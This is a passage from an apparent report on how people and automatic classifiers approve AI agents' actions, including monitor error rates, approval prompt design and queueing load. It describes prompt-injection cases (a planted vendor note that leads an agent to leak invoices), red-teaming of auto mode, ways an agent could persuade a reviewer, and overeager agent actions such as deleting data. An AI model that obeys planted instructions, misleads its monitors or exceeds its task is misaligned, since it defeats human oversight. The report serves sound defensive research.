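Mitchell and colleagues combine many of these causes into the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". When an agent does the work and a person approves it, the person practises less, follows less of what is going on and increasingly approves whatever sounds fluent. Developers who use those approvals to train or evaluate later agents will favour agents whose plans are short, confident and easy to skim, which gives the next reviewer even less reason to look closely.

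The studies above support the early steps. The last step is a prediction, which this position paper does not measure. The paper also addresses the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. It argues that a search engine returns a document for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent acts while the person is still trying to follow its plan. It supports better displays but argues that they are probably not enough, because reading an explanation takes the same attention that reviewers are already short of.

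People may still review well when software asks them fewer, larger questions. The 39 per cent rejection rate for plans supports this, as does the behaviour of experienced users. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, citing Anthropic's usage data, reports that new users of Claude Code let it approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent after 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching for trouble, which works only for actions that can be undone.

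In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the assigned task. Participants who decided on each action individually, from plain-language descriptions, blocked 59.6 per cent of these seven. That is far higher than the 13.6 per cent in the Anthropic study, although the tasks were very different. The unwanted actions also made up 39 per cent of the total, and the study took only about 11 minutes, so participants had little time to tire.

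Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They received an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but they approved 67 per cent of the unwanted actions they were asked about, compared with 40 per cent in the first group. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. The groups are not perfectly comparable, because the rules determined which prompts people saw and Yan assigned some late recruits only to the group with rules. Still, the result suggests that asking fewer questions is not enough to improve the answers. If people review plans better, it is probably because plans contain more to judge.

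### Approving plans

Reviewing a plan lets a person approve the purpose and the method together, before the agent has changed anything. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes plan review among the forms of oversight that go beyond approving or rejecting single actions.

People can rubber-stamp plans too. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners for *Waypoint*. Six skimmed plans, limited their time on them or passed straight through. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they expected to check the code later. The paper also cites HULA, a deployed system in which engineers approved 82 per cent of plans. Postponing the check makes sense if the agent only writes code, but not if the plan includes deleting a database.

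Felder and colleagues then built a tool that separates a plan into assumptions, decisions and tests that the result must pass. Sixteen developers used both this tool and the ordinary plan displays of Claude Code or Codex. With the new tool, they directed more of their changes at what the software should do and how to verify it. They also spent longer on the review, so an operator has to allow for the extra time.

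Approving a plan achieves little if the agent doesn't follow it. Felder and colleagues cite an analysis of 16,991 runs of programming agents, in which the agents often departed from the plans they had been told to follow. Approval of a plan therefore needs the same enforceable limits as any other approval.

### Giving the approver independent context

Suppose a user asks an agent to send an outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent follows an instruction planted in a vendor's note, copies the raw invoices into a file and asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so an approver can tell that sending it would break the user's rule only by checking the earlier steps.

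*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni et al., 2026) used cases like this to test four kinds of approval prompt. Each of 80 people saw one kind and made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests.

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
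| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the last version, the prompt showed the approver that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, but not whether this broke the rule. A separate monitor supplied this information from its record of the agent's actions, without using the agent's account of them.

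Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the consequence seemed to help further, but it may have made no difference: the adjusted reduction compared with the full log was 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. People still approved some violations that depended on several linked steps, 7 out of 30 with each display. Half of the requests were unsafe, so the study did not test how well people review when unsafe requests are rare.

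The better prompt took about twice as long to answer as the short description. At the median times, a hundred requests a day would take 55 minutes instead of 27. In a separate test, the monitor detected 89.2 per cent of 120 violations, and an approver who trusts the display is unlikely to notice the rest.

A clear display can also create false confidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident in their decisions, but were not meaningfully more accurate. Operators should judge a new display by the errors people catch, because users may prefer it for other reasons.

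### Requiring a second person

Two approvers should catch more than one, but how much more depends on whether their mistakes are independent. If they are, and each approver catches 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, together they catch only about 25 per cent (1 − 0.864²). If each instead catches 75.8 per cent, as in the best condition in the study by Hossain and colleagues, together they catch about 94 per cent. In these examples, a second approver adds more when the first already reviews well.

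Two people who read the same misleading prompt will often make the same mistake, and they may also rely on each other. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to help people find rare targets. Having two people search together did not help, and neither did forcing people to respond more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also raised false alarms.

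To keep the two judgements separate, the operator can have the second approver check the records directly and write down a decision before seeing the first approver's. The choice of second approver also matters. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) points out that when an agent writes code, a team may count the agent as the author and the person who launched it as an independent reviewer. That person usually wants the task finished. A better second approver for deleting the last backup of a customer's data is someone who gains nothing from the deletion and can refuse it without penalty.

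If two of a hundred daily requests are irreversible, requiring a second approval only for those adds two reviews a day. Requiring it for all hundred would double the workload and bring back the fatigue.

### Limiting the load

Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks, along with regular work done without the agent to preserve skill. These measures address real causes, but the Anthropic study suggests that limiting the number of prompts can do little on its own. Even early in a session, testers caught only about 17 per cent of dangerous commands. An operator who ended every session before the fiftieth prompt might avoid the fall to 5 per cent but still miss about five in six dangerous commands.

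A limit helps more when it is combined with a filter. Suppose an approver receives 1,000 requests a day, one of which is dangerous. If an automatic check correctly clears 950 of the harmless ones, the approver has 50 left and has time for the fuller prompts that Hossain and colleagues tested. The dangerous request is then one in 50 instead of one in 1,000. But if the check wrongly clears the dangerous request, the approver never sees it.

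## Does an automatic approver do better?

The best-documented automatic approver is Claude Code's auto mode, whose design and error rates Anthropic published in March 2026. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, current versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan unless a setting changes the default. For many developers, auto mode's classifier has already replaced the permission prompt.

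### Which actions the classifier reviews

Most actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code first applies the user's own allow, ask and deny rules. It then allows read-only actions, such as searching files, and also allows edits to files in the project folder. Anthropic exempts these edits because version control keeps the earlier text, so a developer can review them later. The classifier reviews the rest, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the machine. It also reviews edits to a short list of protected files, such as Claude Code's own settings, even inside the project folder.

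Exempting edits from the classifier's checks saves time but can let risky changes through. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on tasks that were deliberately vague about which targets the agent could touch, and found a miss rate well above Anthropic's. Machine Heart's summary, *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, puts the rate at 81 per cent across 128 scenarios. Ordinary requests are usually clearer than these, so the figure doesn't represent normal use. Many of the risky changes were edits to project files, which took a bypass channel. The classifier never received them, so a better classifier would not have stopped them.

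An operator could send every edit to the classifier, but many risky edits do no harm until something runs or publishes them. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes a trade-off between stepping in when the agent writes a risky change, which will often block harmless work, and waiting until the change takes effect, which leaves fewer chances to stop it. Later versions of Claude Code wait in at least one case. The agent can write a script that would send secrets outside the project, but by default the classifier blocks the agent from committing or pushing it.

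### A fast filter and a slower review

The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March 2026 and on Sonnet 5 by September. Anthropic's fixed instructions tell it how to work out what an action does and what the user authorised. The operator can add trusted destinations, actions to block and exceptions. The classifier has more than twenty default blocking rules, including rules against destroying data and switching off security logs. It has to judge an action by its effects instead of its wording, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the script.

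Each review has up to two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no, without reasoning, and is instructed to block when in doubt. Actions it clears then run. If it flags an action, the same model receives the same text again with an instruction to reason carefully before deciding. This second stage can reuse most of the work from the first, so it takes less computation than a fresh review.

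In the case of the forty branches, the first stage would flag the deletion command. The second would compare the command with the user's vague request and block it. Claude Code would tell the agent to find a safer way and not to work around the block. The agent could then list the branches and ask the user.

### Hiding the agent's explanations

The classifier originally received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic has since added the project's file of standing instructions and left out calls that only look things up. Claude Code removes all the agent's explanations and all tool output from what the classifier sees.

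Without the explanations, the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. An agent about to delete a colleague's branch may have written that the branch definitely belongs to the user, and a classifier that read this might accept the claim. Removing tool results guards against planted instructions. A file might contain an instruction to send the project's passwords to a web address "for validation". The classifier never reads that instruction, but it can still block the transfer because the user didn't ask for one.

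The drawback is that the classifier lacks facts it sometimes needs. If the agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't distinguish an ID the agent looked up from one it invented. Anthropic accepts this drawback and has reduced it in a few places. For example, the classifier now blocks a forced deletion if the target's name appears only in earlier tool output. The agent has to write the exact path in the command so that the classifier can evaluate it.

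Anthropic also tried adding the agent's messages and the tool results, which made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, possibly because the transcript became longer and the agent's framing influenced the decision. With tool calls alone, the classifier had the fewest misses but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

OpenAI made the opposite choice for Codex, whose reviewer receives the agent's visible messages and the tool outputs, but not its private reasoning, and can look things up. The reviewer could find out who owns job "abc123", but it can also read planted text and the agent's excuses. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. Yang and colleagues' experiments suggest that tool outputs help mainly when the user has stated the limits of the task, so neither design is clearly better for every request.

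### The March 2026 error rates

Anthropic measured the classifier's false alarms (harmless actions it blocked) and misses (dangerous actions it let through). The harmless actions came from 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees. The dangerous ones were 52 real cases of overeager behaviour and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | False alarms | Misses, real overeager actions | Misses, synthetic leaks |
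|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only what the first has flagged, so it can cancel a block but never add one. It therefore cannot increase false alarms or reduce misses. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. The first stage alone would stop about nine of the dangerous actions, along with 849 harmless ones. Both stages together would stop about eight dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones, so adding the second stage would let through roughly one more dangerous action but avoid about 800 needless interruptions.

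Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the action. Needless blocks usually do little harm in auto mode, because the agent tries another way, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. A deletion that the check misses may be permanent. But a strict check protects no one once users switch it off, which is OpenAI's stated reason for letting its automatic code reviewer miss a few more defects. An operator could keep the first stage's stricter verdict for irreversible actions and use both stages for the rest.

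Denials alone are weak evidence of a classifier's value. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that about 10 per cent of Gusto's session transcripts included a denial, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, a session of 26 harmless actions has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one denial (1 − 0.996²⁶).

### How little 52 cases settle

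The classifier let through nine of the 52 overeager actions, a miss rate of 17 per cent. If those 52 were a random sample of such actions, the 95 per cent interval for the true rate is about 9 to 30 per cent. The 1,000 synthetic leaks give a much narrower interval, about 4 to 7 per cent, but they are invented cases.

Anthropic took the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they are not a random sample either. Overeager actions that nobody noticed are missing, and a classifier may well miss more of those. The first-stage figure of 6.6 per cent also doesn't correspond to a whole number of actions out of 52. It may be an average over repeated runs, but Anthropic doesn't explain it.

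### Later tests of auto mode

Anthropic has changed the classifier's model and instructions since March, so those rates describe an older version. In a pilot that summer, Apollo Research inserted synthetic failures and attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by telling it more about the project, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then retested it on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught.

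The miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent across the shared and withheld attacks combined. The gain on withheld attacks is the more useful result, because it shows that the improvement extended beyond the examples Anthropic was given. Anthropic warns against taking 7 per cent as the rate for real work, since the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

The company also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

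The difference could arise even if the modes were equally safe, because flagged sessions are not a random sample. Suppose developers ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and 63 in each mode contained serious unintended harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the harmful share of flagged sessions would be 6.3 per cent in manual mode and 2.4 per cent in auto mode.

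Users also chose their own mode. An engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode and checks each call himself when he works on production infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious harm simply because the work is riskier. Other differences could favour manual approval in the comparison, for instance if auto-mode sessions run longer and so have more chances to go wrong. A fair test would assign the mode at random for similar tasks.

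### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's Auto-review is the closest comparison. It reviews only requests to act outside the sandbox, the restricted area where Codex normally works. Trębacz and colleagues reported in April 2026 that it approved 99.1 per cent of such requests in a sample of the company's own traffic. It denied 90.3 per cent of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3 per cent of synthetic actions caused by planted instructions. The 99.3 per cent figure covers only running outside code, stealing secrets and uploading data. Including deletion and data tampering lowers it to 90.2 per cent, although the researchers considered most of the extra misses too minor to block.

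OpenAI's Codex checker missed 9.7 per cent of overeager actions and Anthropic's missed 17 per cent, but OpenAI's cases were synthetic and Anthropic's were real. When Yang and colleagues gave both products the same ambiguous tasks, Codex's checker approved more of the out-of-scope actions than Anthropic's did. Published rates from different test sets therefore can't show which checker is better.

### Adding a person to the classifier

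An operator could also have a person approve every command, to catch the ones the classifier misses. The effect can be calculated directly from the study in which 1,053 testers each encountered one dangerous command, because Anthropic ran the classifier on the same commands.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier missed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
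| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The classifier alone stopped 937 commands, or 89.0 per cent. Requiring both approvals would have stopped 943, or 89.6 per cent. The testers' reviews would have stopped six commands that the classifier missed, but people would have had to answer every remaining prompt in 1,053 sessions.

Inattention explains only part of this. At their overall refusal rate, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that got past the classifier, but they refused only six. The commands that the classifier missed were evidently harder for people to recognize too, perhaps because the danger was less obvious.

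People using the best display in Hossain and colleagues' study refused 75.8 per cent of dangerous requests. Reviewers that careful would catch 88 of the 116 that the classifier missed, and the two checks together would stop 97 per cent. That is probably optimistic, since it assumes that the classifier's misses are no harder for people to spot than other dangerous requests.

### Shared blind spots

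A second model is cheaper than a second person, and it doesn't tire. How much it helps depends on how often both models miss the same action. If each has a miss rate of m and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both miss a dangerous action is:

P(both miss) = m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

With m at 17 per cent, both models would miss 2.9 per cent of dangerous actions if their errors were uncorrelated. If their errors always coincided, both would miss 17 per cent and the second model would be useless. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used panels of models to check product data for online shops, found that correlations between judges' errors averaged 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. If approvers' errors were correlated to the same degree, two from the same family would both miss 10.4 per cent of dangerous actions, and two from different families 7.7 per cent. Using different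 families is better, but it would still leave more than twice as many misses as uncorrelated errors would.

Large panels have the same limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how the sentences in 1,000 pairs were logically related. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs; if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single model 71.8 per cent. Kohli calculates that the nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. Human readers also disagree about many of these pairs, so errors about dangerous commands could be more or less correlated than this.

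A model can also check its own work, and this is where shared errors matter most. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude assesses each conversation straight after responding. Claude Fable 5 flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated as potentially harmful, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. The check takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. It is meant to catch people who misuse Claude, which a model with the full context is well placed to do. It would probably work less well on the agent's own mistakes, since a model that has wrongly treated a branch as the user's is likely to make the same mistake when it checks.

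### New evidence instead of another opinion

Approvers from different families still share a blind spot if they all read the same text, because a command's text may not show what the command does. The programmer Simon Willison raised this problem when auto mode became the default. A project's instructions might tell the agent to download a helper package before running the tests, and the package might steal data. He doubted that any version of auto mode could prevent this and preferred to run agents without access to anything they could damage.

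Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give a simpler example. The command "make clean" removes temporary files in most projects, but a file in the project decides exactly what it deletes. In one project, it may delete the source code and the whole history. Their system, Caper, finds out by running the command first:

1. It saves a copy of the agent's isolated workspace, which has no network access.
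2. It runs the command there and records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it tried to open. The agent doesn't yet receive the output.
3. It gives an approving model a short report of these effects, along with the user's request.
4. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the changes and releases the output. If not, it restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

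The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks with a harmful tool. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. They also varied what the approving model received.

| What the approver received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The command alone | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| The full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
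| The conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Seeing more of the conversation made the approver more suspicious of both dangerous and safe commands. It could tell them apart only when it was shown their observed effects. With the report, a weaker approving model also blocked far fewer safe twins, but slightly more of its dangerous tasks ended in harm, so an approver still needs good judgement even with evidence.

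Wu and colleagues also compared Caper with auto mode's design on 682 tasks from a separate benchmark. Harm occurred in 14.8 per cent of tasks with auto mode's own rules and classifier, and in 10.0 per cent when Caper replaced the classifier inside Claude Code. The 14.8 per cent is not the product's error rate, because the researchers ran auto mode's classifier on GPT-5.6 Luna instead of an Anthropic model. In their own test software, harm occurred in 19.7 per cent of tasks with no approver and in 6.7 per cent with Caper.

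Caper added little delay. A typical decision took about three seconds with or without the report. But Caper can undo only what happens inside the workspace, so it can't test-run an email or a payment. A tool may also behave differently when it runs again.

### Fixed rules and people as second checks

A fixed rule makes different errors from a model because persuasive wording has no effect on it. If a user tells Claude Code "don't push", the classifier applies that limit, but the limit can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation. A deny rule stays in force and applies in every mode, including the one that skips permission checks. Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, told Vorwerck that they use deny rules to ban recursive deletes and rely on the classifier for everything else.

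Most limits can't be written as such rules. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared the security instructions that developers write for Claude Code with its built-in controls. An automatic count found that the controls could enforce 16.6 per cent of the instructions, which the paper describes as an overestimate. Enforcing "Never commit secrets", for instance, requires checking what a file contains, but a permission rule can match only a command, a path or a web domain.

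A person is most useful as a second check on the few actions that can't be judged from the transcript alone. At Garner Health, a healthcare company, the platform manager has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Whether a message is appropriate depends on relationships that no classifier can look up.

### The case for automatic approval, and the objections

The main advantage of an automatic approver is consistency. In the tester study, the testers' refusal rate fell as sessions went on, while the classifier's block rate stayed level. An automatic approver also has only one job. Trębacz and colleagues point out that the agent is under pressure to finish its task and may treat approval as an obstacle, whereas a separate reviewer gains nothing if the action goes ahead.

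However, one flaw in a shared classifier lets the same dangerous action through at every company that uses it, whereas a thousand developers overlook different things. Defenders can reply that a shared flaw is also easier to fix, as Anthropic's work after the Apollo pilot showed, while nobody can quickly retrain a thousand developers. But this helps only if somebody finds the flaw before it does damage, which depends on continued outside testing.

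A classifier can also be misled by what it reads. Auto mode hides the agent's explanations from it, which removes one source of persuasion, but the classifier still has to interpret the user's words, and most of the misses Anthropic examined came from reading too much into them. People can be persuaded too, and they usually read the explanations that auto mode hides. A classifier is probably harder to mislead than a hurried person, though a fixed rule is harder to mislead than either.

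The objection about accountability is harder to answer. When a person approves a deletion, someone can ask for their reasons and hold them responsible. A classifier can't be held responsible, and the developer who turned it on never saw the command. One reply is that a developer who approves prompts by reflex is only formally accountable. The Gusto engineer is stricter, and told Vorwerck that "you're still responsible for what happens". On that view, whoever decided which actions the agent could take without human approval is responsible, and the company should record who made that decision.

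Anthropic wrote in March that someone who had been checking every action carefully would arguably be worse off with auto mode's classifier. In August it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

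## What happens when requests outrun the governor, or it stops working?

When the governor sends a high-stakes change to a person, the change waits until that person is free. Automatic approvers usually answer within seconds, so queues form mainly behind people. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures of systems in which several agents interact. Long waits begin well before reviewers reach their limit, and they also affect how carefully people review.

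### Why waits grow before the limit

A reviewer who spends three minutes on an average request can clear 20 an hour. If requests arrived exactly four minutes apart and each took exactly three minutes, no request would wait. But real requests bunch together, and some take longer than others. The reviewer falls behind in busy spells and can't work ahead in quiet ones, because there is nothing to review.

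The average wait before a review starts is:

W = λ / (μ × (μ − λ))

Here λ is the number of requests that arrive per hour, μ is the number the reviewer can clear per hour, and utilisation is λ/μ. W is the average wait. When μ is 20 and 15 requests arrive an hour, W is 15 / (20 × 5) = 0.15 hours, or 9 minutes. At 19 arrivals an hour, it is 19 / (20 × 1) = 0.95 hours, or 57 minutes. By Little's law, the average number of requests waiting is the arrival rate multiplied by the average wait.

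| Arrivals per hour | Utilisation | Average wait | Average number waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 3 minutes | 0.5 |
| 15 | 75% | 9 minutes | 2.3 |
| 18 | 90% | 27 minutes | 8.1 |
| 19 | 95% | 57 minutes | 18 |
| 22 | 110% | Grows without limit | Grows by about 2 an hour |

The formula assumes one reviewer who takes requests in order of arrival. It also assumes that requests arrive at random, independently of one another and at a steady average rate, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. The figures are long-run averages, which exist only if arrivals stay below capacity. At 22 requests an hour, the backlog grows by about 16 in an eight-hour day and carries over to the next.

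The curve is so steep near the limit that small changes there have large effects. Cutting arrivals from 19 to 15 an hour removes about a fifth of the requests but 84 per cent of the wait. Adding a second reviewer to the same queue would cut the 57-minute wait to under one minute. An operator who saves money by keeping reviewers busy 95 per cent of the time therefore makes requests wait much longer.

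### A few slow cases delay everyone

Two reviewers can have the same average speed and very different queues. The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula drops the assumption about exponential review times and shows how much their spread matters:

W = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) / 2 × S

Here ρ is utilisation, S is the average review time, and c² is the variance of review times divided by the square of their average. If every review takes equally long, c² is 0. In the examples above, c² is 1, and the formula gives the same 9 and 57 minutes. The table keeps 15 arrivals an hour and an average of three minutes per review, and changes only the spread of review times.

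| Review times | c² | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Every request takes 3 minutes | 0 | 4.5 minutes |
| Exponential | 1 | 9 minutes |
| 95% take 1 minute, 5% take 41 minutes | 8.4 | 42.5 minutes |

During one 41-minute review, about ten more requests arrive and wait behind it. If the operator sends the slow cases to a second reviewer, the quick requests wait about nine seconds on average and the slow ones about 22 minutes, and the second reviewer is busy only half the time. This works only if someone can recognise a slow case before the review starts, which is easy for a request to delete forty branches but not for a one-line command that sets off a long investigation.

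Agents also tend to send requests in bursts, as when one finishes a plan and proposes ten actions at once. An approximation called Kingman's formula accounts for this by replacing (1 + c²) with (a² + c²), where a² measures the spread of the gaps between arrivals, as c² does for review times. If a² is 4 and review times are exponential, the wait at 15 arrivals an hour rises from 9 minutes to about 22. The approximation is most accurate when the reviewer is nearly always busy.

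### Requests that never reach the front

An operator may try to protect important work by reviewing urgent requests first. Suppose 12 urgent and 7 routine requests arrive each hour, and the reviewer always takes an urgent one if any is waiting, but finishes the current review before switching. The average waits are:

W(urgent) = R / (1 − ρ₁)

W(routine) = R / ((1 − ρ₁) × (1 − ρ))

R is the average time until the current review ends, which is 2.85 minutes here. Urgent requests take up 60 per cent of the reviewer's capacity (ρ₁), and all requests 95 per cent (ρ). Urgent requests wait 2.85 / 0.4, or about 7 minutes, and routine ones wait 2.85 / (0.4 × 0.05), or about 2 hours 20 minutes.

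Priority shifts the waiting from urgent requests to routine ones without reducing it, so the average over all 19 requests is still 57 minutes. If urgent requests alone reach 20 an hour, they take up all the reviewer's time and the routine ones go unreviewed, even though nobody decided to refuse them. A dashboard that tracks only urgent requests won't show this.

Priority labels also lose their value if requesters choose their own. Someone whose routine request has waited two hours will probably mark the next one as urgent. Once everyone does this, every request waits 57 minutes again, including the truly urgent ones. The governor should assign priority itself, based on facts such as the deadline and the harm a delay would cause.

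### Denials that come back

Agents often resubmit a denied request in another form. If new requests arrive at rate λ and a share p of reviews leads to another submission, the reviewer's total load is λ / (1 − p). With 15 new requests an hour and one review in five leading to another, the load is 18.75 an hour, and the average wait for a review rises from 9 to 45 minutes. If one in four leads to another, the load reaches the reviewer's limit of 20 an hour and the queue has no stable length.

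An agent can rewrite a request in seconds, whereas a person who has to rewrite one may give up. But resubmitting isn't always wasteful. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's own use, in which an automatic reviewer examined 720 of 10,000 actions and denied seven. The agent continued by a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

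These ratios affect how many reviewers are needed. If a person had to review all 720, about 208 agent actions an hour would produce 15 requests an hour. If only the last three reached a person, 50,000 actions an hour would produce the same load. OpenAI notes that the ratios depend on the work and on how much the agent may do without asking.

An operator can reduce wasteful resubmissions by giving the agent a reason for each denial. Anthropic does this in auto mode, where the agent usually recovers from a mistaken denial with one retry. If the agent submits the same request again with no new evidence, the governor can repeat its earlier answer without taking up a reviewer's time.

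### Why busy reviewers check less

Habituation isn't the only reason for hurried approval. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, show mathematically that a fully attentive reviewer can also have good reason to check less when the queue is long. They model work that an AI drafts and a person checks. Each extra minute of checking makes an error less likely to escape, but it also delays everything behind it. The reviewer should check a draft only if its risk of error exceeds:

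π* = θ / (κ × K)

K is the loss from an error that escapes, κ measures how quickly checking finds errors, and θ is the cost of using an hour of the reviewer's time. Congestion raises θ, which raises the threshold.

In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, risky drafts become more common while everything else stays the same. Risky drafts take longer to review, so the queue grows, and the risk threshold for checking a draft rises from about 11 to 33 per cent. By their formula, a draft with a 20 per cent risk would get about 19 minutes of checking before the change and none afterwards. They point out that busy periods often bring riskier work, so checking may fall just when it would help most.

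This behaviour is reasonable only if the reviewer counts the right losses. A support worker with a target of 40 refunds an hour feels the effects of delay immediately, but may never learn of a fraudulent payment. To that worker θ looks large and K looks small, regardless of what the shop would lose. The operator can correct this by setting a minimum standard of review for dangerous actions, however long the queue is.

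The model also assumes that errors occur by chance. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that a fixed threshold lets anyone trying to get past the check learn which cases receive no scrutiny. They suggest making some checks random, so that even a low-risk request may get a full review.

### When AI shortens the queue

AI can relieve an overloaded reviewer by summarising requests or preparing decisions. Bartolucci and Vivo show that it does so only if:

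review time + (chance of an escaped error × time to repair it) < time to do the work manually

Suppose a reviewer takes three minutes per request without help. With an AI summary, each review takes one minute, but one approval in 50 goes wrong and takes two hours to repair. Including repairs, the average is 1 + 120/50 = 3.4 minutes per request, so the summary makes the overload worse. If another team does the repairs, the reviewer's queue gets shorter, but the company has more work overall.

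Even a lower average time per task doesn't guarantee a shorter wait, because rare, long repairs make the times vary more. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, a task takes an hour manually and 51 minutes with AI, including repairs. Review times vary much more with AI, with c² at 1.25 instead of 0.10. At one task every two hours, their formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes for manual work and 42 minutes with AI. AI shortens the wait only when the manual team is more than about 76 per cent busy, because the time saved then outweighs the extra variation.

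They also calculate what share of its tasks an already overloaded team must put through AI to stop the queue growing. With the same figures and 1.1 tasks arriving an hour, that share is 61 per cent. At 1.2 tasks an hour no share is enough, because even if AI assisted with every task, the work would take 61 minutes of human time for every hour available.

These results come from a model of a single team and haven't been tested on real approval queues. An operator can apply them by recording the total time people spend on each request, including any work that comes back later, such as repairs, which the average time per click would miss.

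### Review in name only

An overloaded organisation can let the queue grow, or it can keep the queue short by spending less time on each request. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, argues that many will do the second, and that review then becomes nominal. It continues on paper, but nobody examines the material to the required depth. Real review is possible only while:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of items submitted, L is the time it takes to review each one properly, and C is the time reviewers have. Naito expects lasting overload where people remain accountable for errors, review capacity grows slowly, and anyone can submit.

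Patent offices provide some evidence. Naito cites research on patent examiners who got less time per application when they were promoted. They then searched less, granted more patents and granted weaker ones on average. Overload can also be sudden. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and trade press linked the surge to drafting with AI. An office that could examine only as many applications as arrived in November would have ended December with about 52,000 more waiting, or 1.7 months of work.

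More reviewers help, but Naito calculates that they postpone overload for only a limited time if the load grows at a compound rate. At 30 per cent growth a year, doubling capacity postpones overload by 2.6 years. Even a permanent 95 per cent cut in the load postpones it by only 11.4 years. Slowing the growth postpones it for far longer, so Naito proposes limiting how much enters review.

The argument is weaker for a company's own agents than for a patent office. A patent office can't easily tell the public to stop filing, but a company decides how many agents it runs and can pause them. If its review becomes a formality, the company has chosen to let its agents produce more than its people can check. An online shop or public service that accepts requests from customers' agents is more like the patent office.

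### Open or closed when there is no answer

A governor can also stop answering because a server crashes, a network connection drops or the only authorised reviewer is on holiday. The system then either fails open and lets actions proceed, or fails closed and holds them.

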